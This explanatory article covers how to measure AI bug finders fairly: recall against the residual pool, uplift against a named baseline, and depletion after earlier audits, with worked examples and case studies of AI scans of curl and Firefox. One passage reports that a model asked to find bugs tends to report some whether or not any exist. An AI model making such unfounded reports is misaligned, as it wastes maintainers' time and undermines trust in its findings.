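# Measuring how good an AI bug finder is when some code has been audited more than other code

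## What does the number of bugs an AI finds measure?

Companies and open-source projects now use large language models to search code for security flaws, and they usually report the result as a count. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning with the company's Claude models produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Such a count depends both on the AI system's skill and on how many flaws the code contains, which varies enormously. Specialists have reviewed some code for decades and machines have tested it around the clock, while nobody has looked closely at other code since its author wrote it. A system that finds one flaw in heavily reviewed code may be more skilled than a system that finds a hundred in code nobody has checked. To measure skill, an evaluator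 has to account for how many flaws there were to find.

### Bugs and the ways of finding them

A bug is an error that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definition as a weakness in code that, when exploited, damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or a service stops working. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public label that ties one vulnerability to particular versions of the software, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

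The number of bugs an AI finds doesn't show their severity, a rating of how much damage a vulnerability could do, often on a scale from low to critical. For example, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites 271 bugs that Mozilla credited to a single AI model in one release of its Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

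Long before language models, people looked for vulnerabilities by auditing code, which means reading the source code and looking for mistakes. They also used static analysers, which check code against rules for dangerous patterns without running it, and fuzzers, which run the software on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and check for crashes. A piece of code's audit history is all the searching it has already been through, whether by people, fuzzers, static analysers or earlier AI scans.

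### How an AI finder works through a repository

An AI bug finder consists of a model, a harness and a search budget. The harness is the set of prompts, tools and checking steps that turn the model's output into bug reports. The term "finder" also covers a human team or a conventional tool. The target is the fixed version of a codebase that a finder searches.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that Anthropic built around its Mythos Preview model. The researchers put the software and its source code in a container, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. The model rates how likely each file is to contain bugs, from 1 (nothing that could go wrong, such as a list of constants) to 5 (such as code that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins). Separate copies of the model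 then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, guesses at possible flaws, runs the software to test its guesses, and either writes a bug report or states that it found nothing. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built a more elaborate system, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). One stage maps the repository and writes a queue of narrow tasks, which around fifty hunting agents work through at once. An independent agent then tries to disprove each finding. Later stages merge findings that share a root cause and trace whether an outside attacker could reach the flaw. Cloudflare added these checks because, in its experience, a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any.

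A finding is one report from a finder, and it may be true, false or a duplicate. Yield is the number of distinct, confirmed bugs that a finder reports in a target, and it can be far smaller than the number of findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate bugs in 281 open-source projects as of May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. Carlini and colleagues describe sending the most severe bugs to human reviewers first, so the reviewed batch was probably not a random sample and the 90.8% may not apply to all 23,019.

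### One count, two unknowns

Suppose that everyone agrees on the yield. The residual pool is all the bugs present in a target when a search begins; call its size N. (Divide N by the size of the code, usually in thousands of lines, and the result is the residual density.) Each bug has a detection probability, the chance that a given finder reports it in one search. Now score each bug 1 if the finder reports it and 0 if the finder misses it. The yield Y is the sum of the scores. Over many repeated searches a bug's average score equals its detection probability, and averages add, so the expected yield is

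E[Y] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = N × p̄

where p̄ is the average detection probability across the pool. Nothing in this step requires the bugs to be equally hard, or requires the discovery of one to have no bearing on the discovery of another.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a blog post by one of the company's data scientists, derives the same relation for fuzzing. If a product has B bugs, each with probability p of showing up on any one input, the probability that a given bug hasn't shown up after n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct bugs found is therefore B × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). Real bugs differ in how easily an input reaches them, so the post sorts them into groups, each with its own p, and adds up the expected counts.

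Recall is the share of the residual pool that a finder reports, Y divided by N. Its expected value is p̄, so it is the natural measure of skill on a given target. If evaluators don't know the pool, they can compute recall against a stated reference set instead. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) does this by scoring AI reviewers on 40 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities at one organisation.

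In a hypothetical case, finder A searches code that has had little auditing, while finder B searches code from which years of earlier work have removed most of the bugs.

| | Finder A, neglected target | Finder B, hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Residual pool | 400 | 10 |
| Yield | 40 | 5 |
| Recall | 10% | 50% |
| Bugs left after the search | 360 | 5 |

By count, A is ahead eightfold. By recall, B is ahead fivefold.

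With real software, nobody knows the first row of that table. An evaluator who knows only that A reported 40 bugs cannot tell whether the pool was 50 bugs and recall 80%, 400 bugs and 10%, or 4,000 bugs and 1%. The count is the pool size multiplied by recall, and the evaluator knows neither. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. Those could be most of the bugs in OpenBSD or a small fraction of them.

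The same equation applies when field biologists count animals. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander*, a study of creeks in central Texas, recaptured too few salamanders to estimate how many its surveys had missed, so it used raw counts. According to the study, counts confound abundance with detection probability, and comparing places by count assumes the same average chance of detection everywhere. Ranking bug finders by their yield on different targets assumes instead that the targets contain similar pools of bugs. Differences in how the targets were previously audited are enough to make that assumption false.

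Luck also affects measured recall, especially on B, the hardened target, because it has so few bugs left to find. The security company Tenable notes in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that rule-based tools give the same output for the same input, while AI models can differ from one run to the next. If finding each of B's ten bugs is an independent coin flip, the standard deviation of the yield is about 1.6, so a second search could easily report three bugs or seven, for a recall of 30% or 70%. If each of A's bugs independently has a 10% chance of being found, the standard deviation of A's yield is 6, which moves its recall only between about 8.5% and 11.5%.

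B's fivefold lead in recall may well understate its advantage in skill, because the bugs left in hardened code are probably harder to find than those in neglected code. To learn how much better B is, somebody would have to run both finders on the same target.

### Uplift needs a baseline

For bug finding, uplift is a finder's recall divided by the recall of a named baseline on the same residual pool and at the same budget. Suppose a fuzzer, run on the hardened target with the same budget as B, reports 2 of the 10 bugs. B's recall is 50% and the fuzzer's is 20%, so B's uplift over the fuzzer is 2.5.

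The size of the pool cancels out of that calculation, because 5/10 divided by 2/10 is 5/2. An evaluator can therefore compare two finders on the same pool without knowing its size, which is the best reason to insist on a shared pool. The ratio still applies only to that target. On neglected code full of easy crashes, the same fuzzer might find as many bugs as B.

Budgets have to match because a finder that searches more is more likely to detect each bug. By Microsoft's formula, a bug with a 1% chance of turning up in any one run has about a 10% chance of turning up within ten runs and a 63% chance within a hundred. For bugs like this, a finder given a hundred runs would show an uplift of more than six over the same finder given ten.

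The baseline needs to be stated because the word "uplift" has no settled meaning. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that leading AI organisations define it in contradictory ways. One paper from the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use it for the harm a user could do with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow.

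*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared people with and without AI tools on hacking tasks, with 157 participants in total. On the easiest of three attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but most of the study's estimates for completing whole attacks were not statistically significant. In this trial, the baseline is an unaided human, and uplift is a difference rather than the ratio used in the definition above.

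An AI bug finder's uplift depends on what it is compared with. When Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the same harness as Mythos Preview, those models found a fair number of the same underlying bugs. Mythos Preview's uplift in finding bugs may be modest compared with those models, but it could be large compared with a fuzzer.

### Skill, safety and added bugs

People use bug counts to answer at least three questions: how skilled the finder is, how safe the target is, and how many bugs the finder catches that existing tools would have missed. Recall and uplift measure skill, but the other two questions need different quantities.

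The safety of code depends on the bugs that remain in it. In the example, after developers fix every reported bug, 360 remain in the neglected target and 5 in the hardened one, so the target with the larger yield is still the less safe one. A yield of zero doesn't prove that code is safe either. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, starts from the point that a year of fruitless fuzzing would not prove that a program has no vulnerabilities. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug, and hold that some risk always remains. Böhme also notes that his estimates cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. This restriction matters a good deal for AI finders, because one finder can nearly exhaust a target that still contains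 many bugs another could find.

The number of added bugs depends on overlap. If the fuzzer's 2 bugs in the hardened target are among B's 5, B adds 3. If they are different bugs, B adds all 5, with the same recall and uplift. Overlap between AI models may be slight. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the software supply chain company Echo ran three models on the same versions of three open-source projects, with one harness and one validation process. Echo reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues, of which one came from all three models, 20 came from two, and 100 came from a single model. If some of these are false alarms peculiar to one model, the real bugs overlap more than the potential issues do. But in curl, a widely used code library that other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview added only one low-severity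 vulnerability, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI.

Which of these questions matters depends on who is asking. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how skilled it is, especially on hard targets. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach the next threshold, "Critical", by finding zero-days and building working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that OpenAI has since placed its Astra model at that level.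 Finding many bugs in neglected code would be weak evidence for such a decision, because the threshold is defined partly by how hard the targets are.

Maintainers, who are often unpaid, care about what a tool would find that their current tools miss, and how many hours they would spend reading its reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A maintainer choosing a tool would want to know how many of those 99 reports describe problems that the projects' existing fuzzers and scanners would have missed. The false alarm rate also matters to maintainers, and recall does not measure it.

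Outside evaluators have to compare bug finders from rival companies, often with no control over which code each company searched or how much it spent. Epoch AI faced this problem in June 2026. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI did not conclude from this increase that skill had jumped, because spending on such searches had probably jumped too and earlier models might have found the same bugs. It considered it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

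## What did AI scans of curl and Firefox find, and what can such cases show?

Two scans with Mythos Preview in spring 2026 left opposite impressions of the model. It found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox but one in curl, whose lead developer concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Both projects publish detailed accounts of their security work, which show who had searched the code before each scan and, for curl, what others found afterwards.

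### A year of AI scans at curl

Curl moves data across the internet, as a command-line tool and as a library inside other software. It has an estimated thirty billion installations and about 176,000 lines of code in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and can make dangerous mistakes doing so. Long before AI tools became useful, the project fuzzed its code, ran static analysers and went through several paid audits.

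Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, reported in his weekly email *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* that the team had worked through 809 potential issues from two AI security companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, and that about 15% were real problems. He already thought the easy fixes were mostly done. By the following May, the two companies' tools and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVE identifiers.

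The same post describes the Mythos Preview scan. Stenberg had accepted Anthropic's offer of access to the model for open-source projects, but he never received it. Someone else ran the scan and sent him a report, which he received on May 6. The scan covered 178,000 lines, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

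More vulnerabilities soon followed. In late May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) counted twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record for the project. Reports were arriving at more than one a day, about double the 2025 rate. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* put the number of confirmed vulnerabilities at eighteen, and all eighteen came out with the June 24 release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) lists four as medium severity and fourteen as low. The oldest had been in curl since March 2001.

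The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. When they reopened in August, they didn't get the flood of reports they had feared. Stenberg's emails from that month mention seven reports in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. On August 24 he posted that three vulnerabilities were pending, that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE ran its own system on curl and sent in 29 reports. Six of them became CVEs, out of ten in total that came with the September 2 release.

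On September 15, Anthropic reported a flaw it had found with OSS Scanner, its scanning service for open-source projects. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, the first at that level since October 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks because of it. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the number of vulnerabilities then awaiting release. Two more were added before the release on October 14, and *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 24 security fixes. On November 5, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, and the team confirmed five. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and the first half of the year alone had produced more than the previous three years combined.

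### What the May result can still mean

Stenberg wrote in late May that security problems surely remained in curl. He never believed that it had almost no vulnerabilities left, which is one way to read the May scan. The later releases prove him right if the flaws in them were already there when Mythos Preview searched. But curl's developers constantly add new code, and they made 531 commits (recorded changes to the code) for the June release, 525 for September's and 476 for October's. Some of the 81 vulnerabilities could have entered curl after the May scan, in which case Mythos Preview could not have found them.

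curl's vulnerability records (2026) settle this for a good part of the September batch, because each record names the version in which a flaw first appeared. Three of AISLE's six date from versions 7.45 to 7.71. Three that other people found date from versions 7.44 to 7.82. The May scan examined code that came dozens of releases later, so all six flaws were in it.

Later finds like these set an upper limit on a finder's recall. In May, Mythos Preview reported one of at least seven real vulnerabilities then present, so its recall on vulnerabilities was at most one in seven, or 14%. The limit drops each time somebody finds another vulnerability that was already there in May, and it can rise only if the team withdraws one.

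The six missed flaws also show that a statement of coverage is weak evidence that the covered code has no flaws. The May report listed curl's certificate-checking code as covered, yet one of the six is a failure to enforce a certificate check in an unusual configuration. The report also gave a count of zero for memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors where a program uses memory it should not. One of the six is such an error, and it had been in curl since version 7.44.

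The later months also show that AI tools in general had not reached their limit on curl. According to *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, basically all of the thirteen vulnerabilities then pending came from people who had used AI to some extent.

Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the Mythos setup found issues to a higher or more advanced degree than earlier tools had, though he said the model might be much better on other code. All the earlier AI tools had led to more bug fixes in curl than Mythos had. He called this natural because the first tools "had many more and easier bugs to find", and new bugs were slowly getting harder to find as the team fixed the old ones.

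Mythos Preview may have had fewer bugs to find than its predecessors, but it did not run short of them, since other finders reported dozens of vulnerabilities in the following months. Those reports don't rule out the other part of the explanation, that the remaining bugs were harder to find. Stenberg's conclusion also still holds as a statement about how little evidence the scan gave. One would expect a low yield from a heavily searched target if Mythos Preview were no better than the earlier tools, but one might see the same yield if it were much better and the remaining bugs were much harder to find.

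The search may also not have been very thorough. One person, whom Stenberg chose not to name, ran it once. The report describes a hand-driven analysis in which copies of the model read files in parallel and a main session re-checked each candidate against the source, with no automated static analysis. Near the top, the report said that finding anything in curl's most heavily used code was unlikely because others had audited it thoroughly. If the model worked from that assumption throughout, it may have searched that code less thoroughly.

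A single run also shows only part of what a finder can do. A finder with a 10% chance of reporting a given bug in one run would need 22 independent runs to have a 90% chance of reporting it. Anthropic's researchers had run Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD. Nobody has published how much computing the curl scan used, so an evaluator cannot tell how much of the low yield was due to the model and how much to limited computing.

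The high-severity September flaw gives some support to the idea that the May search was thin, because the same company found it. But Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic doesn't seem to state officially which model the service uses. Anthropic could have found the flaw because of a newer model, a better harness or more runs. If the flaw entered curl after May, it has no bearing on the May scan.

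### AISLE's six to zero

AISLE sells AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, and it presents the August episode as a contest it won. Fort (2026) gives the score on curl as "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort argues that the comparison was unusually clean because Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before AISLE ran its system, and because curl's maintainers decided which findings were real.

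These facts agree well with curl's own publications. *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0* (Stenberg, 2026) lists all six identifiers that AISLE claims. The three records mentioned above name Stanislav Fort of AISLE as the finder. In *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, Stenberg described a long queue of reports still to assess, most of them from AISLE, and said some were already known to be real vulnerabilities.

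AISLE's running total also matches Stenberg's. In its customer story about curl, AISLE claims 18 of the 24 CVEs in the October release and 35 over twelve months. It found 5 in autumn 2025, 6 for the June release and 6 in August, which with the 18 makes 35. Stenberg writes that no other group or individual has ever found as many in curl. The customer story has at least one error, because it dates the first Mythos scan to June, a month after Stenberg received the report.

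The evidence that AISLE's system is better than Mythos Preview is much weaker. By August, the curl team had spent months fixing bugs that Mythos Preview and Codex Security had reported. A finder that has already reported most of what it can detect will find little new the next time, however skilled it is. Suppose a target has 20 bugs, and two equally good finders can each detect 10 of them, including 5 that both can detect. The first finder searches, and the developers fix the 10 bugs it finds. If both finders then search, the first finds nothing and the second finds 5.

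However, AISLE had already searched curl in autumn 2025 and again before the June release, and those searches had missed the old flaws it found in August. It must have been lucky, searched harder or improved its system. The company mentions important product improvements in late summer 2026. Whatever the reason, AISLE's earlier failure to report those flaws was a poor guide to what it could find a few months later, and the same may be true of Mythos Preview's empty result.

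The two sides also differed in effort, in ways nobody has measured. Stenberg describes several AISLE engineers spending a lot of time and energy on curl over about a year, and he praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. The finder here is therefore the company's staff together with its software. On the other side, a maintainer with hundreds of other things to do reported that his tools showed nothing new.

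Severity also complicates the score. All six flaws AISLE found were low-severity. The September release also fixed a medium-severity flaw, credited in the records to Martin Dukek, and Anthropic found the high-severity one three weeks after Stenberg's post about the empty lists. Scoring finders by the worst flaw each found in August and September would put Anthropic ahead.

AISLE (2026) made a similar comparison after the June release, crediting itself with 6 of the 18 CVEs, the next AI-powered organisation with 3, and researchers using Anthropic and OpenAI models with 1 each. The comparison left out the other 7. Nearly everybody who reported flaws to curl by then had used AI, and AISLE calls its own system "model-agnostic", so credits by organisation cannot show which models are better at finding bugs.

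### The moving bar for a vulnerability

The yield in all these comparisons depends on what the curl team accepts as a vulnerability. The team's verdicts on four batches of AI-assisted reports from 2026 look like this:

| Search | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | at least 6 | at least 21% |
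| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The June batch came from a security engineer at Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and presumably used its models. Those 22 reports were issues of varying seriousness, so the low confirmation rate is not as bad as it looks. The differences between the other batches also mean little. If Mythos Preview's true confirmation rate were 11%, the same as the November batch's, there would still be a 44% chance of at least one confirmation among its five claims.

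More importantly, curl's standard for a low-severity vulnerability changed during the year. Stenberg writes that the project is gradually raising it and now classes more far-fetched cases as "just a bug". Many AI reports describe odd combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and publishing a CVE for each one makes work for maintainers and users without protecting anybody. The project can't drop the low category entirely, because CVE programme rules let a reporter appeal and get an identifier from someone else.

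The team rated 5 of OSS Scanner's 45 claims in November as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 were real problems. Three of the other claims were not bugs at all, and the fix proposed in the fourth would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. A stricter or laxer team could have counted anywhere from 0 to 41 vulnerabilities for the same findings. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Some of that difference arose because the scanner labels too many bugs as vulnerabilities, and some because the bar for vulnerabilities was higher, but the published counts don't separate the two.

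The same scan can therefore look better or worse depending on what counts as a confirmed claim. A smaller share of claims turned out to be vulnerabilities in the November scan than in the May scan. But 91% of the November claims identified a real problem of some kind, compared with about 15% of the 809 issues from autumn 2025. A maintainer would probably care more about the second comparison, since false alarms waste the most time.

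### Firefox and the later model

Mythos Preview also scanned Firefox after another AI model had, which put it at a disadvantage, but it found more vulnerabilities. Anthropic first scanned the browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, over two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic says that it covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 unique reports. Mozilla had encouraged the company to send its findings in bulk without validating each one. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's April announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from its first evaluation of Mythos Preview.

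Depletion is the removal of bugs by earlier searches, which tends to take the easiest first. It could help explain why Mythos Preview found so little in curl. In Firefox, Mozilla had already fixed the bugs Opus 4.6 found when it tried Mythos Preview, so the remaining bugs were fewer and probably harder to find. An equally good finder should then have found fewer bugs than Opus 4.6. Depletion therefore makes the jump from Opus 4.6's 22 bugs to Mythos Preview's 271 harder to explain without a better finder or a bigger search.

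The jump also limits how high the first scan's recall could have been. Of the bugs Mozilla has described publicly, one was 15 years old and another was 20. If nearly all of the 271 already existed during the first scan, its recall was at most about 7.5% (22 of 293 vulnerabilities).

But both the model and Mozilla's methods changed between the scans. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement to much more capable models and much better techniques for directing them, running them at scale and filtering their output. After fixing the first set of bugs from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing fuzzing systems. The harness lets a model write and run test cases to confirm suspected bugs or discard them. Mozilla started with small experiments on Opus 4.6, then spread the work over many virtual machines, each searching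 one file. It added steps for removing duplicates, judging severity and getting fixes shipped, and it adjusted the system using constant feedback from the engineers who received the bugs.

The scope also changed. Anthropic's first scan covered thousands of files, while Mozilla's system concentrates on particular files and functions, chosen by human judgement and automated signals. One early focus was flaws that would let an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser break out into the rest. For these searches, Mozilla let the model modify the part it assumed the attacker controlled. Mozilla says such flaws are very hard to find with fuzzers, so the code where they occur may have held more bugs than code that fuzzers had tested well.

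Mozilla's post gives no computing budget for either model. Without one, nobody can calculate Mythos Preview's uplift over Opus 4.6.

The closest thing to a fair comparison between Mythos Preview and other models comes from the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Mythos Preview found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111 internally. Roughly a third of those 111 were bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, a third were bugs that other models found in the same harness, and a third came from fuzzing and other methods. So Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of the month's fixes and other models for about 37, a ratio of more than eight to one. But Mozilla may well have given Mythos Preview, the newest model, most of the machine time, and in February and March the other models had already found some of the bugs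 they were able to find.

The timing of the increase in fixes gives some reason to credit the model. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was in use. The total then jumped to 423 in April. Mozilla says that swapping in a new model was trivial once the system was in place, and that each upgrade made the whole system better at finding bugs, demonstrating them and explaining them. Mythos Preview was probably a substantially better bug finder than Opus 4.6 on this code, but how much better is unknown. Rerunning Opus 4.6 on the same version of the code, with the final harness and the same budget, would have given a much clearer estimate of the difference.

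The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The result is therefore better evidence that Mythos can find many bugs quickly than that it can find bugs too hard for the best human researchers.

Mozilla also learned from the bugs its system did not find. Researchers had previously used a particular kind of trick to get past one of Firefox's defences, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block all tricks of that kind. In the logs, Mozilla could see the models trying that route many times and failing. An evaluator with these logs can tell that the models looked in the right place and the defence worked. Without the logs, a report of zero bugs could also mean that the models never tried.

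### Chosen targets and unreported failures

Neither project was a random sample of software. TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws* reports that Anthropic picked Firefox for its first scan mostly because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source projects. Scanning such a project is a sensible way to show that a model can find bugs in code that experts have already searched, but a poor way to estimate how the model does on ordinary code, or even on other well-tested code, as curl's single vulnerability shows. Firefox is also far larger than curl, so it can be well tested and still hold many more bugs.

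AISLE chose its target after seeing the result it would be compared with. Fort treats this as a strength, because AISLE couldn't have altered a baseline that was already public. But AISLE could choose whether to run its system and, afterwards, whether to publish the result. If the system had found nothing, a company that sells bug finding would have had little reason to say so. Anthropic has the same incentive when it picks which scans to announce. Stenberg sells support for curl but had no bug finder to promote, which is partly why his post about the single Mythos vulnerability is valuable.

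Publicity can also change how much searching a target gets. AISLE credits Stenberg's May 11 post with setting off a wave of research into curl that led to the record number of CVEs in June. Stenberg dates the surge in good reports to around March, so the post can't be the whole cause. But if it drew even a few dozen more people to curl, the June count partly reflects how much attention the code received. Closing curl to reports in July had the opposite effect, since a finder that succeeded then had nowhere to send its report.

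Failed searches rarely leave any record. Stenberg writes that countless people and AI systems probe curl's code every day, and that the project cannot tell how many there are or who runs them. Suppose a hundred equally skilled finders search curl in the same month, each with a 5% chance of finding something new. About five will find something to announce, and the rest will probably announce nothing.

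## How do earlier audits change the bugs that remain?

Stenberg thought Mythos Preview found little in curl partly because the first AI tools had already found the easier bugs. When earlier searches have removed the easier bugs, a finder's recall will be lower than on the original code, even though its skill is the same.

### One finder, three searches

Suppose a target contains 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. In one search, finder A has an 80% chance of detecting each easy bug and a 5% chance of detecting each hard one. Developers fix everything A reports before the next search and add no new bugs. A's chance of detecting a bug is the same in every search, even if it missed that bug before.

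On average, A's first search finds 80 easy bugs and 5 hard ones, or 85 of the 200 in total. That leaves 20 easy bugs and 95 hard ones. The second search finds 16 of the easy bugs and about 5 of the hard ones, and the third finds about 3 easy bugs and 5 hard ones.

| Search by A | Easy bugs present | Hard bugs present | Expected yield | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 85 | 42.5% |
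| Second | 20 | 95 | 21 | 18% |
| Third | 4 | 90 | 8 | 8% |

If A kept searching, almost no easy bugs would be left, so its recall would fall towards 5%, which is its chance of detecting a hard bug.

Recall drops only because the pool mixes bugs that A is more likely to detect with bugs it is less likely to detect. If A had a 42.5% chance of detecting every bug, it would still find fewer bugs in each search (85, then 49, then 28), but its recall would stay at 42.5%. Two searches would leave 66 bugs, compared with 94 in the mixed pool.

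Recall falls in this way whenever bugs differ in difficulty, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Let m be the chance that one search misses a particular bug. The chance that two independent searches both miss it is m². Averaged over the whole pool, the share of bugs that survive both searches is

mean of m² = (mean of m)² + variance of m

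The first term is the share that would survive if all bugs were equally hard to find. The variance can't be negative, so differences in difficulty can only leave more bugs behind. In the example, the first term is 33% and the variance is 14%, so 47% of the bugs survive, or 94 of 200.

### Uplift after earlier searches

Finder B has an 80% chance of detecting each easy bug, the same as A, and a 20% chance of detecting each hard one, four times A's chance. On the original pool, B would find 100 bugs and A would find 85, so B's uplift over A is 1.18. After one search by A, the uplift rises to 1.7. After two, B would find about 21 of the remaining bugs and A about 8, an uplift of 2.8. With more searches by A, the uplift would approach 4.

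B's uplift over A therefore depends on the target's audit history, and neither 1.18 nor 2.8 means much without it. Readers can't tell from the 1.18 alone that B is far better on hard bugs, or from the 2.8 alone that the two are equal on easy ones.

Earlier audits affect comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. For example, if Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both searched the same version of Firefox, Mythos Preview's uplift over Opus 4.6 would probably be larger if that version included Mozilla's fixes for the bugs Opus 4.6 had already found.

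### How unequal real bugs are

The best-known data on bug difficulty come from IBM. Ed Adams, who worked there, examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and published the results in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce the data in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. They sort the bugs that IBM fixed by how many years of use, on average, pass before a user runs into a given bug:

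| Average years of use per failure | Share of fixed bugs | Share of failures users would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 to 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

The pattern hardly varied across the nine products. Bugs in the rarest group, at 5,000 years per failure, made up 31% to 34% of the total in each.

If a finder ran this software and hit each bug at random, at the rate users did, fifty years of running time (one year on fifty machines) would uncover about 13% of the bugs. Fixing those would prevent about 82% of the failures. Another fifty years would uncover only about 6% more of the bugs. The real share of rare bugs was probably even higher, because the data leave out bugs so rare that nobody reported them.

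The rare bugs hardly matter to ordinary users, but they matter much more for security, because an attacker can search for the one strange input that triggers a bug and then use it as often as they like.

Researchers have also measured the difficulty of individual bugs directly. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, describes an experiment in which each program went through fifty separate debugging runs, so the same bugs could turn up repeatedly. *Software reliability* reports an experiment with repeated runs in which the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected. Each correction cut the failure rate by roughly the same proportion, so the first few corrections removed most of the failures.

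In *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, Littlewood (1981) argued that early fixes improve a program more than later ones, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to be found and fixed first. Earlier statistical models had assumed that every bug caused equally many failures, so a program's failure rate was proportional to the number of bugs left in it. A review article, *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995), calls the way Littlewood's model assigns a failure rate to each bug rather ad hoc. That criticism is fair for the model's exact predictions, but the argument about early fixes only requires that the rates differ.

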